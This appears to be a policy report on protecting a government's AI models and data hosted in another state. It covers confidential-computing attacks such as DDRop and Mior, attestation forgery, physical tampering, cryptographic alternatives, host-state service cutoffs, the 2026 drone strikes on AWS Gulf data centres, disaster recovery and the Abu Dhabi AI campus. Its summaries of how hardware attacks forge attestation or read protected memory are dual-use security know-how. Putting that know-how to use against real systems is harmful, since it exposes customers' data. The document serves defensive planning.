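The DDRop attack, published in September 2026, works on current DDR5 memory and needs $159 in parts (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026, *DDRop*). It makes a server's memory silently ignore some updates, so the processor keeps reading old data. The old data still decrypt correctly, and the processor does not check their freshness, meaning whether they are current. On Intel TDX, the researchers read a victim's protected memory and forged the measurement of a machine they controlled, which could then pass attestation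 as a trusted one. The effect on AMD's chips was more limited, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*. Both manufacturers again replied that the attack was outside their threat models.

Other attacks needed no physical access, so the chips are meant to resist them. In May, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reported using software alone to extract the root secret used for attestation from AMD's EPYC Milan processors. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes an attack of the same name that lets a malicious hypervisor read and change the memory of VMs protected by SEV-SNP or forge their attestation reports. In November, The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) covered Mior together with Skyfall, which also exposes data in these VMs.

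Manufacturers can often correct software attacks with new firmware, and A's verifier can refuse machines that have not installed it. New firmware helps less once someone has copied a chip's root secret, because it cannot replace a secret built into the silicon. A's safest response would be to stop accepting reports from the affected generation of chips.

Physical attacks are harder to fix. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) traces Battering RAM and TEE.fail to the repeating ciphertext and concludes that a fix requires different encryption hardware inside the processor. An early version of SGX for personal computers resisted these attacks because its ciphertext changed with every write, but Intel discontinued it, partly because it was slow. Sakurai therefore considers waiting for a hardware fix unrealistic as of 2026.

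Intel recommends a mode called cryptographic integrity, which adds a check for tampering but gives only partial protection. De Meulemeester and colleagues found that it would stop an attacker from altering other customers' memory through DDRop, but the attacker could still forge the attestation of their own machine. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* records that the company fixed one firmware flaw that required physical access to exploit, even though it considered the attack outside its threat model.

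### An attacker who owns the building

Confidential computing suits a company that trusts its cloud provider's physical security but worries that an administrator might look at its data. The administrator controls the software but cannot easily open a server unnoticed. The host state can order the operator to hand over control of the system software, and it can also send a technician to install a device in the server that costs less than the technician earns in a day. De Meulemeester and colleagues list access compelled by law enforcement or a government among the ways an attacker could install such a device.

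B might not have to touch A's servers, because it could extract the attestation key from a server of its own and use it to impersonate one of them. If the verifier in A checked only that the attestation report came from a genuine chip, it would send B the key that decrypts the model weights.

No public report describes anyone using these attacks outside a laboratory. Fitting an interposer normally means shutting the server down, which A would notice. After the restart, the VM would have to pass attestation again before it got any keys. A could treat every unexplained restart as a possible break-in and release no keys until its own staff had inspected the machine. This would be tedious in a hall where parts fail every week, and it would not help if someone had fitted the interposer before delivery.

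Confidential computing therefore makes secret copying harder to do and easier to notice, even when the host state is the one copying. A privileged administrator can copy an unprotected VM's memory from their desk in a few minutes. If the VM is protected, someone has to interrupt the service, open the machine and install a device that an inspector could find. This raises p, the guest's chance of discovering the copying. The remaining risk is greatest for secrets that B wants badly enough to accept a chance of being caught.

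### Enclosures that erase their keys

One defence against physical attack is to destroy the keys when somebody opens the machine. The best hardware security modules, which store master keys, already do this. A mesh of fine conductors surrounds the circuit board, and sensors detect drilling, extreme cold and unusual voltages. If the mesh breaks, a battery-powered circuit erases the keys before the intruder reaches them.

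A security module is easy to seal because it is small and runs cool. An AI server with eight GPUs produces more than 10 kilowatts of heat and needs regular repairs. Its enclosure would need openings for thick cables and for cooling pipes or large volumes of air, while still keeping out tools and probes. Each repair would also erase the keys, so A would have to send someone to inspect and reseal the server before it could return to service.

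Manufacturers have started to build tamper detection into some chips. AMD's new Versal TR devices have a second chip full of sensors bonded to the back of the main one, and do not start if someone removes the sensor chip, according to TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*. The devices are meant for uses such as defence systems and network equipment, and are not server processors or AI GPUs. AMD expects to supply samples from the second half of 2027 and does not claim that the devices are tamper-proof. A GPU with similar protection would still leave the server's main memory exposed unless the server's designers protected that too.

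Erasing keys protects only against disclosure and some tampering. B could still stop the service by deliberately shaking the rack or drilling into the case, and an earthquake could also stop it. A would need a safe copy of the keys elsewhere, and preferably a second set of machines.

### Checking which machine sent the report

Ordinary attestation shows that a report came from a genuine chip of a certain type, but not whose chip it is. Sakurai's proposal, TEE Anchor, adds that information. The machine's owner reads each processor's unique number from manufacturer-signed data and issues a certificate for it. The verifier then accepts a report only if the chip that signed it has such a certificate. Because the manufacturer's certificate ties each attestation key to one chip, a key stolen from a different machine fails the check. In Sakurai's tests, this took about 5 milliseconds per attestation.

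The manufacturers have their own versions. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements work in nearly the same way, but only for Intel's chips. AMD gives registered cloud companies a special signing key that identifies reports from their machines. A would do better to issue the certificates itself, after its own staff had recorded each chip at delivery. If the operator issued them, C could order it to certify a machine that A had never seen.

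Such certificates would stop B from passing off another server as A's, but would not prevent an attack on the registered server itself. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can physically reach the organisation's own machines, and the host state can do this. A certificate also stays valid if B moves the server to a police laboratory, so detecting the move would require a separate check on the chip's location or a guard in the hall.

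The connection between the user and the server has a related weakness. Research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that an attacker could let a client check a genuine machine's report and then divert the client's encrypted data to a different machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* reports that his team tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented this. The problem affected Meta's private AI processing for WhatsApp, among other systems. Sakurai argues that checking the owner's certificate would also reduce this risk, since the attacker's machine would not have one.

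### The example of Private Cloud Compute

In June 2024, Apple announced a more complete design, Private Cloud Compute, for the servers that answer AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. By Apple's description, the servers delete each request after processing it, and administrators cannot log in remotely to see it. Apple publishes the servers' software so that outside researchers can inspect it. A phone encrypts its request only for servers whose software measurement appears in a public log. If Apple gave one server special software, it would therefore have to record that software in the log or the server would lose the phones' traffic.

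Apple also tries to prevent an attacker from singling out one person. A relay run by another company hides the user's network address, and the system that assigns requests to servers has no information identifying the user. Someone who broke into a single server would therefore get only a random sample of requests. To make physical attacks harder, Apple inspects and photographs the components during manufacture, seals each server with a tamper switch, and checks the machines again when they reach the data centre.

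A could copy much of this. Its servers could run without remote logins and store no prompts, and the ministry could publish the approved software along with its measurement. Citizens' devices could then check what software the servers were running instead of relying on the operator's claims.

Assigning requests to servers at random would help A less than it helps Apple. Apple benefits because an attacker would have to compromise many servers to find one particular user, which would make the attack more likely to be noticed. If all of A's servers were in one hall in B, B could reach every one of them. Spreading the requests among servers in several host states would restore some of the benefit, since each host would see only a share of the traffic. Apple also designs its own processors, operating system and phones, but A would have to buy most of these parts from other companies and coordinate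 their inspections.

### The chip maker and its government

When A relies on attestation, it trusts the manufacturer's claim that a chip is genuine and that its firmware works as documented. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American. If A chooses an American operator, so that C is the United States, the technology meant to protect A's data from the operator comes from companies under the same government as the operator. If the operator is from another country, the United States becomes a fourth state in the example.

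A manufacturer could certify a key for a machine with no protection, or sign firmware containing a backdoor, either by choice or because a government ordered it to. There is no public evidence that this has happened, and a company caught doing it would probably lose much of its foreign business. But attestation could not reveal it, because the false report would carry a valid signature. SC Media lists Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, the BSI, among the bodies that, for this reason, question whether confidential computing can deliver real digital sovereignty.

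Confidential computing still reduces the number of people A has to trust. Any of the operator's privileged administrators could read the prompts without it, but once it is in use, a dishonest outsider would need the manufacturer's help, a serious flaw or physical access. Many guest states worry less about a few closely guarded signing keys in California than about several hundred staff and contractors in B. A state that expects conflict with the United States would disagree. It could buy from manufacturers in two countries and require both chips to authorize the release of a key, but suitable AI hardware from a second country may be unavailable or much slower.

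### Computing on data that stay encrypted

Two mathematical methods remove the need to trust the chip. Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with encrypted data and produce an encrypted result that only the customer can read. A toy version of the older RSA system shows how this is possible. It encrypts a number by raising it to the third power and keeping the remainder after dividing by 33, so 2 becomes 8 and 4 becomes 31. A server that receives only 8 and 31 can multiply them to get 248, which leaves a remainder of 17. The customer decrypts 17 and gets 8, the product of 2 and 4.

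This toy system is insecure and can only multiply. Modern schemes can add and multiply, and language models are mostly made of these two operations. But each operation adds a little random noise to the ciphertext, and the server regularly has to run a computationally intensive step to reduce the noise before it makes the data unreadable. The server also has to approximate some parts of a model, such as comparisons, with long sequences of additions and multiplications.

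Multi-party computation divides the data among several servers instead. Suppose a citizen's input is 9 and all arithmetic is modulo 17. Her device picks 12 at random and sends it to one server, then sends 14 to another, because 12 + 14 = 26, which leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 17. Neither number on its own reveals anything about the input. To multiply the input by 3, each server multiplies its own share by 3, giving 2 and 8. The device adds these and gets 10, which is the remainder when 27 is divided by 17. Multiplying two secret numbers is harder because the servers must exchange messages, and running a language model requires an enormous number of these multiplications.

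Secure multi-party computation and homomorphic encryption are both far slower than confidential computing. In 2023, PUMA, a multi-party system that uses three servers, took about five minutes to produce one token with LLaMA-7B, a fairly small model. At that rate, a 200-token answer would take nearly 17 hours. In 2024, THOR, which uses homomorphic encryption, took about 10 minutes on one GPU to process 128 tokens with BERT-base, a text-analysis model with only 110 million parameters. Researchers have since made both methods faster, but neither is close to running a modern chatbot fast enough to answer in the few seconds that a citizen would wait.

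| Method | What B can read | What A relies on | Published cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing | Nothing, unless it defeats the hardware | The chip maker, and nobody tampering with the server | Usually under 20% of output, but 48% in one test with unsuitable software |
| Homomorphic encryption | Usually the weights, but not the prompts | The mathematics, and A's control of its keys | About 10 minutes for 128 tokens, 110 million parameters |
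| Multi-party computation | One server's shares | Too few servers colluding to combine the shares | About 5 minutes per token, 7 billion parameters |

Homomorphic encryption usually encrypts only the user's input, and the server holds the model's weights in readable form. This suits a hospital that sends questions to another company's model. A has put its own model in B, so it would also have to encrypt the weights, which makes the calculation even slower.

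Multi-party computation can hide both weights and prompts if A places the servers in different host states. PUMA assumes that no two of its three servers collude, so three host states in the same alliance would be a poor choice, as with the shares of a master key. The distance between servers would add further delay. If one token required 1,000 successive exchanges, each with a round trip of 35 milliseconds, the messages alone would take 35 seconds.

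A could still use these methods for small calculations that need no language model. For example, a formula that compares a household's income and rent with fixed limits involves only a few operations, so it could run on encrypted numbers at an acceptable speed. The model in B could explain the rules to the citizen in general terms, while her income stayed hidden from the host.

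## Cutting off service, and keeping copies elsewhere

Encryption and confidential computing can hide A's data from B, the host state in the running example, but they don't keep a server running. B can stop the benefits model without reading any files, and so can an attacker that B fails to keep out. A then needs a working copy somewhere else. Copying files and model weights costs little, but a second set of AI chips may cost as much as the first.

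### How a host can make the servers useless

The most obvious way for B to shut down a data centre is to cut its grid connection and turn back fuel tankers. When the grid fails, batteries usually power the data centre for a few minutes until its diesel generators start, and it can then run until its fuel tanks are empty. A generator gets roughly 4 kilowatt-hours from a litre of diesel, so a hall that draws 1 megawatt burns about 6,000 litres a day.

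A cooling failure leaves less time. If the air in a 2,000-cubic-metre hall absorbed a full megawatt of heat, it would warm by 1°C every 2.4 seconds. Walls and metal absorb some of the heat, but the operator would still have only minutes to shut the machines down. Some sites cool by evaporating water, so B could also shut them down by rationing it. Cutting the network cables would leave the model running, but nobody in A could reach it.

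B can also cut off service more slowly, through permits, visas and customs. Suppose A has 125 servers with eight GPUs each, and 1% of the working GPUs fail each month. If B holds spare parts at customs and refuses visas to the engineers who could swap parts between servers, 89% of the GPUs will still work after a year. But only 38% of the servers will have all eight working (0.99⁹⁶), and a large model may need all eight.

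The Estonia–Luxembourg agreement is a useful yardstick for which of these acts would break a treaty.

| Lever | Time until the service suffers | Under a treaty like Estonia's | How B could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seizing the site | At once | Clear breach | Entry in an emergency |
| Cutting network links | At once | Breach if deliberate, because the host may not restrict communications | A damaged cable |
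| Cutting power | Minutes to days | Probably a breach if aimed at the hall; doubtful if the whole district loses power | Rationing |
| Restricting cooling water | Hours to days | The same | Drought |
| Withholding permits | Weeks to months | Unclear | A fire or environmental inspection |
| Refusing visas | Weeks to months | Hard to call a breach unless the treaty promises entry | Immigration control |
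| Holding parts at customs | Months | Hard to call a breach, since the parts are not yet in the protected hall | A routine check |

The Tony Blair Institute expects slower forms of pressure, such as regulatory delays and compliance checks during a trade dispute. It also points out that the failure of a hosted system is harder to identify as a political act than an attack on an embassy, because the cause could be a technical fault.

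A could avoid having to prove B's motive by putting numbers in the treaty. If B promised to issue engineers' visas within 10 days, release parts within five days and give the hall the same priority for electricity as a hospital, a missed deadline would be a breach whatever the reason. B might refuse because it would also be liable for honest delays, including some outside any host's control. For example, the closure of the Strait of Hormuz has held up data centre projects in the Gulf, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026).

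### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The next day, Iranian drones hit two of Amazon's AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Soon afterwards, a drone that landed nearby damaged a third in Bahrain, though it may have been aimed at something else, according to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), calls this the first documented case of a military operation deliberately targeting commercial data centres.

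AWS at first reported only that "objects" had struck a data centre and caused "sparks and fire", as 404 Media noted. About 60 of its services failed in the region. On 2 March AWS confirmed the drone strikes and listed structural damage, loss of power and water damage from firefighting, according to Fortune (2026). The authorities had also cut the electricity because of the fires, according to *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times. Some of the outage therefore came from the emergency response, which a host state would carry out under any treaty.

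AWS divides each region into availability zones, separate sites meant to fail independently. The strikes disabled two of the UAE's three zones at once, so customers who had spread their systems across zones could still lose service. Banking and food-delivery apps stopped working.

On 2 March the database company MongoDB, which runs on AWS, passed on Amazon's estimate that repairs would take "at least a day". By 30 April the estimate was several months, according to MongoDB's *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026). Further attacks disrupted Bahrain in March and April.

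On 15 September, 198 days after the first strike, AWS said it had "exhausted every option" for recovering the data customers still had in Bahrain, according to Arab News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers*. AWS also gave up on data held only in one of the UAE zones but was still trying to recover the other two, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*. AWS gave no date for restoring either region.

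Amazon says most customers in the UAE had resumed work elsewhere by restoring backups or copying data they could still reach. Careem, a ride-hailing and delivery company, reportedly moved to another region overnight and was fully running again the next day, though the account in Centrum.cz's *Íránské drony vyřadily datová centra Amazonu* is second-hand. The software company Kong tried to switch its UAE service to Bahrain, which was caught up in the same war, but Kong's *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026) records that critical AWS services were not responding there either.

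The UAE normally has strict rules about keeping domestic companies' data in the country. After the strikes it let some organisations move their data abroad.

### Why the host's promise does not stop an attacker

A treaty binds only the states that join it. If Estonia's servers had been in Bahrain under the same agreement, Bahrain would have had to keep its police out, but Iran would have had no obligation to Estonia under it. Estonia could not easily have blamed Bahrain either, because the host must protect the hall only to the same standard as its own property.

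Attackers are subject to general international law. The UN Charter restricts when a state may use force. NDTV reported that on 11 March the Security Council voted 13–0 to demand that Iran stop attacking its Gulf neighbours. The law of armed conflict separately covers how states fight during a war, and it applies equally to both sides, regardless of which one started it.

Under these rules, a state may attack only military objectives. According to Just Security, a building qualifies if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A contract between Amazon and an army is not enough, because the particular building must serve the army or be about to do so. A data centre would qualify if it ran targeting software, but not if it stored only park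 rangers' personnel files.

An attacker has to establish beforehand that a building is a military target and, on the prevailing view, must treat it as civilian if in doubt. Iranian state television said that the attacks were meant "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting the enemy, but the law requires the attacker to establish that role before striking. No public evidence shows that any military was using the three sites. If none was, and none was about to, the strikes were unlawful. But Amazon sells cloud services to the US military, and outsiders rarely know what runs in which building.

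Many data centres serve both soldiers and civilians. Once military use makes such a building a military objective, an attacker must still avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage it expects. States disagree about what counts as civilian harm. The United States and Israel treat an indivisible building as wholly military, so they would not count the loss of a hospital's servers inside it, but the International Committee of the Red Cross would. Under either view, mere inconvenience, such as a few days without a banking app, does not count. Lawyers also dispute whether data are an "object" that the law protects at all.

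Just Security argues that attacking a military data centre still offers a definite military advantage when copies exist elsewhere, but that the advantage is smaller and so justifies less civilian harm. UNIDIR would ignore backups when deciding whether the advantage is definite. On either view, having a copy elsewhere does not legally protect the data centre from attack.

A's benefits model is plainly civilian, but A may not know what other tenants are running in the same building. If B's army rents servers there, an enemy of B may be able to attack the building lawfully. Separating the tenants by software does not help because, as Lawfare notes, military and civilian data can still share the same physical machines. States are supposed to take feasible precautions to keep military systems away from civilian ones, so A could ask B to promise in the treaty that no armed forces will use the building.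 A neutral host would reduce the danger but not remove it. The Israeli military reportedly kept intercepted phone calls on Microsoft servers in the Netherlands, and UNIDIR warns that a state at war might be drawn to strike such servers far from the fighting.

### Ukraine's data and a fire in South Korea

Before 2022 Ukrainian law required some government and private data to stay on servers in Ukraine. A week before Russia's invasion of 24 February, parliament passed a law on cloud services that, according to Amazon, allowed the data to move. But the law firm Baker McKenzie found that lawmakers had added a clause banning the processing of some personal data in clouds outside Ukraine, apparently without intending a broad ban.

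On 12 March, 16 days into the war, the cabinet gave clearer permission for state and local authorities to put their systems in foreign clouds. Under further rules described by Transparency International Ukraine, officials could keep copies of public registers in foreign clouds or on disks in Ukraine's diplomatic missions until six months after martial law ended. The rules excluded Russia, occupied territory, and countries under sanctions or allied with Russia.

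The copying had already begun. AWS staff met Ukrainian officials on the day of the invasion, and by that weekend portable storage devices had reached Ukraine through Kraków. Each could hold up to 80 terabytes of encrypted data, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Out of a war zone and into the cloud* (2022). Transporting the devices by road was faster than sending that much data over a 1-gigabit-per-second line, which would take more than a week. Within about four months AWS had received over 10 petabytes (10,000 terabytes) from 42 government authorities and dozens of other organisations. PrivatBank, the country's largest private bank, moved 270 applications and 4 petabytes of data in under 45 days.

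Ukraine managed this with emergency help from foreign companies and few prior arrangements. It also had working electricity and open western borders, which another state might not have.

Liam Maxwell, who led the work at AWS, told the Los Angeles Times in 2022, "You can't take out the cloud with a cruise missile". Drones later disabled AWS's whole Bahrain region. Maxwell was right about customers with copies on several continents, but customers whose only copy is in one region don't have that protection.

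South Korea lost government data in peacetime, from a building on its own soil and under its complete legal authority. On 26 September 2025, batteries caught fire at the National Information Resources Service in Daejeon, a state data centre, and more than 600 government systems went offline. The fire destroyed G-Drive, where civil servants stored their working files. It held about 858 terabytes and had no copy outside the building, reportedly because it was too large to back up. A 10-gigabit-per-second line could have copied it in about eight days, so the obstacle was probably cost.

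### Recovery targets for A's services

Engineers plan for such losses with two targets. The recovery-time objective is the longest outage the owner will accept. The recovery-point objective is how much recent work the owner will accept losing, measured in time. If A copies its case files every night at 2 a.m. and a fire destroys the hall at 6 p.m., it loses 16 hours of decisions. A might choose these targets:

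| Service | Recovery time | Recovery point | What A needs elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case files | 1 hour | 1 minute | A continuously updated copy |
| Citizens' chatbot | 4 hours | None, since A deletes prompts | Weights, software and chips ready to run |
| Officials' draft replies | 3 days | 1 day | A daily backup and borrowed chips |

Continuous copying, or replication, can be synchronous or asynchronous. A synchronous system confirms that it has saved a record only after the second site has stored it too. No confirmed record is lost, but every change waits for a round trip between the sites, and saving may stop if the link fails. An asynchronous system confirms at once and updates the second site a few seconds later. It would meet A's one-minute target and slow the system much less. Both forms also copy mistakes and malicious deletions, so A needs older backups that nobody can alter.

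Failover is the switch to the second site. Suppose it goes like this:

1. Monitoring in A detects that the hall in B has stopped answering (5 minutes).
2. An official decides that the fault will last and orders the switch (60 minutes).
3. A's engineers block the old site from accepting changes (5 minutes).
4. The new site's machines pass attestation, receive their keys and load the weights (20 minutes).
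5. A redirects citizens' traffic and tests the service (15 minutes).

The third step matters if B has only cut the network, because the servers in the old hall may still be running. When the link returns, A could have two case files for the same person with different decisions.

The chatbot would be back after 105 minutes, well within its target. The case files do not need the fourth step, but they would still take 85 minutes and miss their target. Faster machines would help little, because most of that time is spent waiting for one official to decide. If A had authorised a duty officer to switch after 15 minutes without a response, the case files would be back in 40 minutes. The Tony Blair Institute recommends deciding in advance who may order the switch and under what conditions.

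A also needs an exit plan in case B gives notice or the operator's home state orders the company to stop service. The software must be able to run on another company's machines, and A should test this every year by running it there. The plan should name who will collect or destroy the disks in B. A second site run by the same operator would not meet these requirements, because a single order, such as the sanctions that affected the International Criminal Court's staff, could close both sites.

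### Weights copy in hours, but chips have no spare set

A can send its model weights over a 1-gigabit line in a little over two hours, but it can't use them without chips to run them on. An ordinary website can usually move to whatever spare servers a cloud company has, which is largely how Amazon's customers moved out of the Gulf. But no company is likely to keep tens of thousands of advanced AI chips idle in case someone else needs them in an emergency.

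Buying a spare set is expensive. The Wall Street Journal's article puts the cost of AI data centres, including chips, at $50 billion or more per gigawatt. If each chip needs about 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, a data centre with 20,000 chips needs 40 megawatts and costs around $2 billion. According to the article, AI sites also tend to be much larger than the cloud facilities Iran hit, which makes them easier targets.

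Spare capacity is cheaper when every site is in use all the time. Suppose A needs 1,000 chips to serve everyone. With two halls, each needs 1,000 to cover the loss of the other, so A buys 2,000. With three halls of 500, any two are enough, so A buys 1,500. With five halls of 250, any four are enough, so A buys 1,250.

If even that is too much, A can plan for a worse service. It could switch to a smaller model that needs a tenth of the chips, answer urgent questions first, and leave officials to write their own replies for a few weeks. A laboratory halfway through training a frontier model can save its progress and copy the file elsewhere, but it can't resume training until it finds a comparable cluster.

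### Each live copy is another place to steal from

Five halls save A money on chips, but they put readable weights within reach of five host states and five sets of technicians. Suppose each hall independently has a 5% chance of being unavailable when A needs it and a 2% chance of leaking the weights.

| Live sites | Chance that all are down | Chance that at least one leaks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2% |
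| 2 | 0.25% | 4.0% |
| 3 | 0.01% | 5.9% |
| 5 | Under 0.0001% | 9.6% |

The second site cuts the chance of a total outage by 4.75 percentage points and raises the risk of theft by about 2 points. A third site adds almost as much theft risk again but can cut the outage risk by at most another 0.25 points. Extra sites also help less when the same event could disable them all. If there is a 1% chance that one war disables both sites, as happened to Kong, the risk of a total outage with two sites rises from 0.25% to about 1.2%. Moving the second site to another continent would then help more than adding a third nearby.

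Adding stored copies is much safer than adding running ones, because stored copies can stay encrypted with the keys elsewhere. A might therefore run the model in two distant host states and keep encrypted backups in several more places, including its own embassies, as Ukraine's rules allowed. The Vienna Convention clearly protects embassy premises, and one locked cabinet there might hold a terabyte of weights and a country's main registers. However, A could not use the backed-up model until it found chips to run it.

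## The Gulf AI campuses as a test

The planned AI campus in Abu Dhabi combines most of the difficulties described so far. The national security adviser of the host state, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), controls the company that leads the project. American firms are due to run the machines, which depend on American chips. Iran has threatened to attack the site.

### The campus and Stargate UAE

The UAE-US AI Campus, announced during President Trump's visit in May 2025, is a plan for up to 5 gigawatts (GW) of data centres near Abu Dhabi. Its first part is Stargate UAE, a 1-GW cluster that begins with 200 megawatts (MW). People often confuse the two, as The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) points out.

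G42, an Emirati AI company, leads the project, and its subsidiary Khazna is building the halls. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president, controls G42, according to the Reuters report *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), published in The Straits Times. When the partners announced the cluster in May 2025, they named OpenAI and Oracle as its operators. Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank are also partners.

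Reuters puts the cost of the first gigawatt at $30 billion. The UAE's AI minister appeared to give a similar figure for all 5 GW (Cabral, 2026, *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says*). Reuters' account is more plausible, since AI data centres can cost even more than $30 billion per gigawatt. The announcements do not show how the partners split the cost. Under the same deal, the UAE also invests in Stargate's data centres in the United States, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE*.

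The site could have several kinds of user. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, says the finished cluster could connect every Emirati government agency to the most advanced models. The UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, says the campus could serve roughly half the world's population, according to Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026). If another country's foreign ministry or tax office rented a model there, that country would be state A in the running example, the UAE would be B and the United States would be C. OpenAI would also be a foreign user of the site, but its own government is C.

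It is harder to tell what is running. In December 2025 the head of Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund, promised the first 200 MW for the third quarter of 2026. In August 2026 a Khazna executive said builders had enclosed two 100-MW halls and were installing equipment inside, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026). He expected to hand over capacity to customers before the end of the year. In late October The National said it was still unclear how far the work had progressed, and described everything beyond the first phase as only planned. As of early December, public reports did not establish whether any customer was using the site.

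Saudi Arabia's counterpart, Humain, has published fewer details. The kingdom's Public Investment Fund created the company in May 2025. Humain then agreed with Nvidia to build up to 500 MW of capacity over five years, starting with 18,000 chips, according to UA.News' *从石油到人工智能* (2026). It received some Nvidia chips in December 2025, and some government services reportedly run on them, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). If enacted, the kingdom's draft law on AI hubs might let foreign governments rent protected space there.

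### The security terms that are public

The oldest arrangement is between Microsoft and the Emirati AI firm G42. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and took a seat on its board. The companies also signed what Microsoft called a binding agreement on the secure and responsible use of AI, with assurances to the US and UAE governments. That same year G42 gave up its Huawei equipment and its stake in ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, according to CoinGape's *UAE’s Top AI Firm G42 Considers Selling Majority Stake to US Companies*.

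Microsoft told Reuters in May 2024 that it could impose financial penalties on G42 and enforce them through arbitration in London. It could then pursue G42's assets in other countries without relying on Emirati courts. This gives Microsoft leverage over G42, but it would not by itself stop Emirati police from entering a data hall. The agreement is unpublished, so outsiders cannot check whether the UAE government made any promise of its own.

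The governments' framework of May 2025 is mainly about keeping American technology away from China. The UAE promised to bring its security rules closer to American ones and to prevent diversion, in which chips reach someone US law bars from having them. It also promised to match its AI investments at home with investments in American data centres. It has since reaffirmed that commitment, according to *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls.

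Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said at the time that American companies would operate the data centres and offer American-managed cloud services from them. "Operate" could mean several things. Khazna describes handing over capacity to its customers, as a landlord would. Under that arrangement, OpenAI and Oracle would run the servers and software, while an Emirati company would look after the doors, generators and chillers.

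In November 2025 the United States licensed the export of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to each of G42 and Humain, subject to "rigorous security and reporting requirements". According to Just Security, 35,000 chips fill a data centre of about 100 MW. At that rate, Stargate UAE's first 200 MW would need 70,000 chips, its full gigawatt 350,000 and the whole campus 1.75 million. Before July 2026 only a first batch, of undisclosed size, had reached G42.

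A rule in force since 10 July 2026 removed this bottleneck for selected buyers. Emirati government agencies, G42, its cloud company Core42 and eight American companies, including OpenAI and Oracle, can now receive advanced AI chips in the UAE without a licence, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). Everyone else in the UAE still needs a licence, and the rule does not cover Saudi Arabia.

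The exemption also removed a means of control, because Washington had attached its security conditions to the licences. As Just Security says, G42 can now buy chips under the exemption "without the security conditions" that applied to earlier shipments, but the general bans on supplying forbidden users and uses still apply.

The old licences had also limited Chinese companies' remote use of the chips. A later rule, in force since 19 November, restricts some of the same use. It requires a licence for certain shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026). An operator may also need a licence before it starts serving such a company with chips it already has. Public accounts do not make clear how the rule applies to the exempt companies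 in the UAE.

Several documents that a government would want to read before putting its records in Abu Dhabi remain unpublished, including the Microsoft–G42 agreement, the detailed conditions of the 2025 licences, and the contracts that divide the work between Khazna, Oracle and OpenAI. No public document contains a promise that Emirati officials will stay out of the data halls, like the one Luxembourg gave Estonia about its own officials.

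### The withdrawn rule on model weights

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which lasted only a few months, limited chip exports to most of the world and, for the first time, also controlled model weights. It covered unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations. Exporting them would generally have required a licence, and American companies storing them abroad, in places like Abu Dhabi, would have had to meet security conditions.

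Companies were due to comply from 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that the administration no longer planned to replace it, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). Parts of the rule remain in the regulations, including a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips, but BIS enforces that requirement only for certain destinations and for companies with headquarters in China and some other countries.

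The protection of an American model in Abu Dhabi therefore depends mainly on its owner's precautions and contracts. OpenAI has a strong commercial reason to guard its weights, but it also has a reason to open the site on time. No public document rates the site on RAND's scale of security levels.

### If G42 became an American company

G42's and Core42's exemption expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS extends it. Under the rule, if the two companies "fail to become U.S. companies" by then, a phrase it doesn't define, they will have to apply to keep their status. Export lawyers told EnterpriseAM that they had never seen such a condition (*Will G42 become a US company?*, 2026). Becoming a U.S. company could mean registering in an American state, selling a majority of the shares or placing the sensitive parts of the business under a separate American board. Bloomberg reported in September that G42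 had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake.

American ownership would hurt one of G42's main products, the "sovereign AI" it sells to governments in the Middle East and Africa. These governments are supposed to keep legal and political control over what they run on G42's machines. If G42 were American, the CLOUD Act would let US courts order it to produce customers' data stored anywhere in the world. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, thinks this "would fatally compromise the core pitch".

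A sale would change less for customers of Stargate UAE, because Oracle and OpenAI already have to obey American orders. Core42's customers may also be less insulated from those orders than they assume, since G42 says it has entities based in the United States, and an American court could try to use them. But a sale would turn a doubtful American claim into a clear one. It would not remove any Emirati power, because the police and the electricity company would stay the same.

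### Who could do what in Abu Dhabi

| Layer | What is known | Who could disclose | Who could tamper | Who could deny service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | UAE law by territory; US law over American companies and chip exports; no published inviolability | Either government, through orders to companies | Unknown; no such order is public | Either government, through orders, permits, sanctions or export rules |
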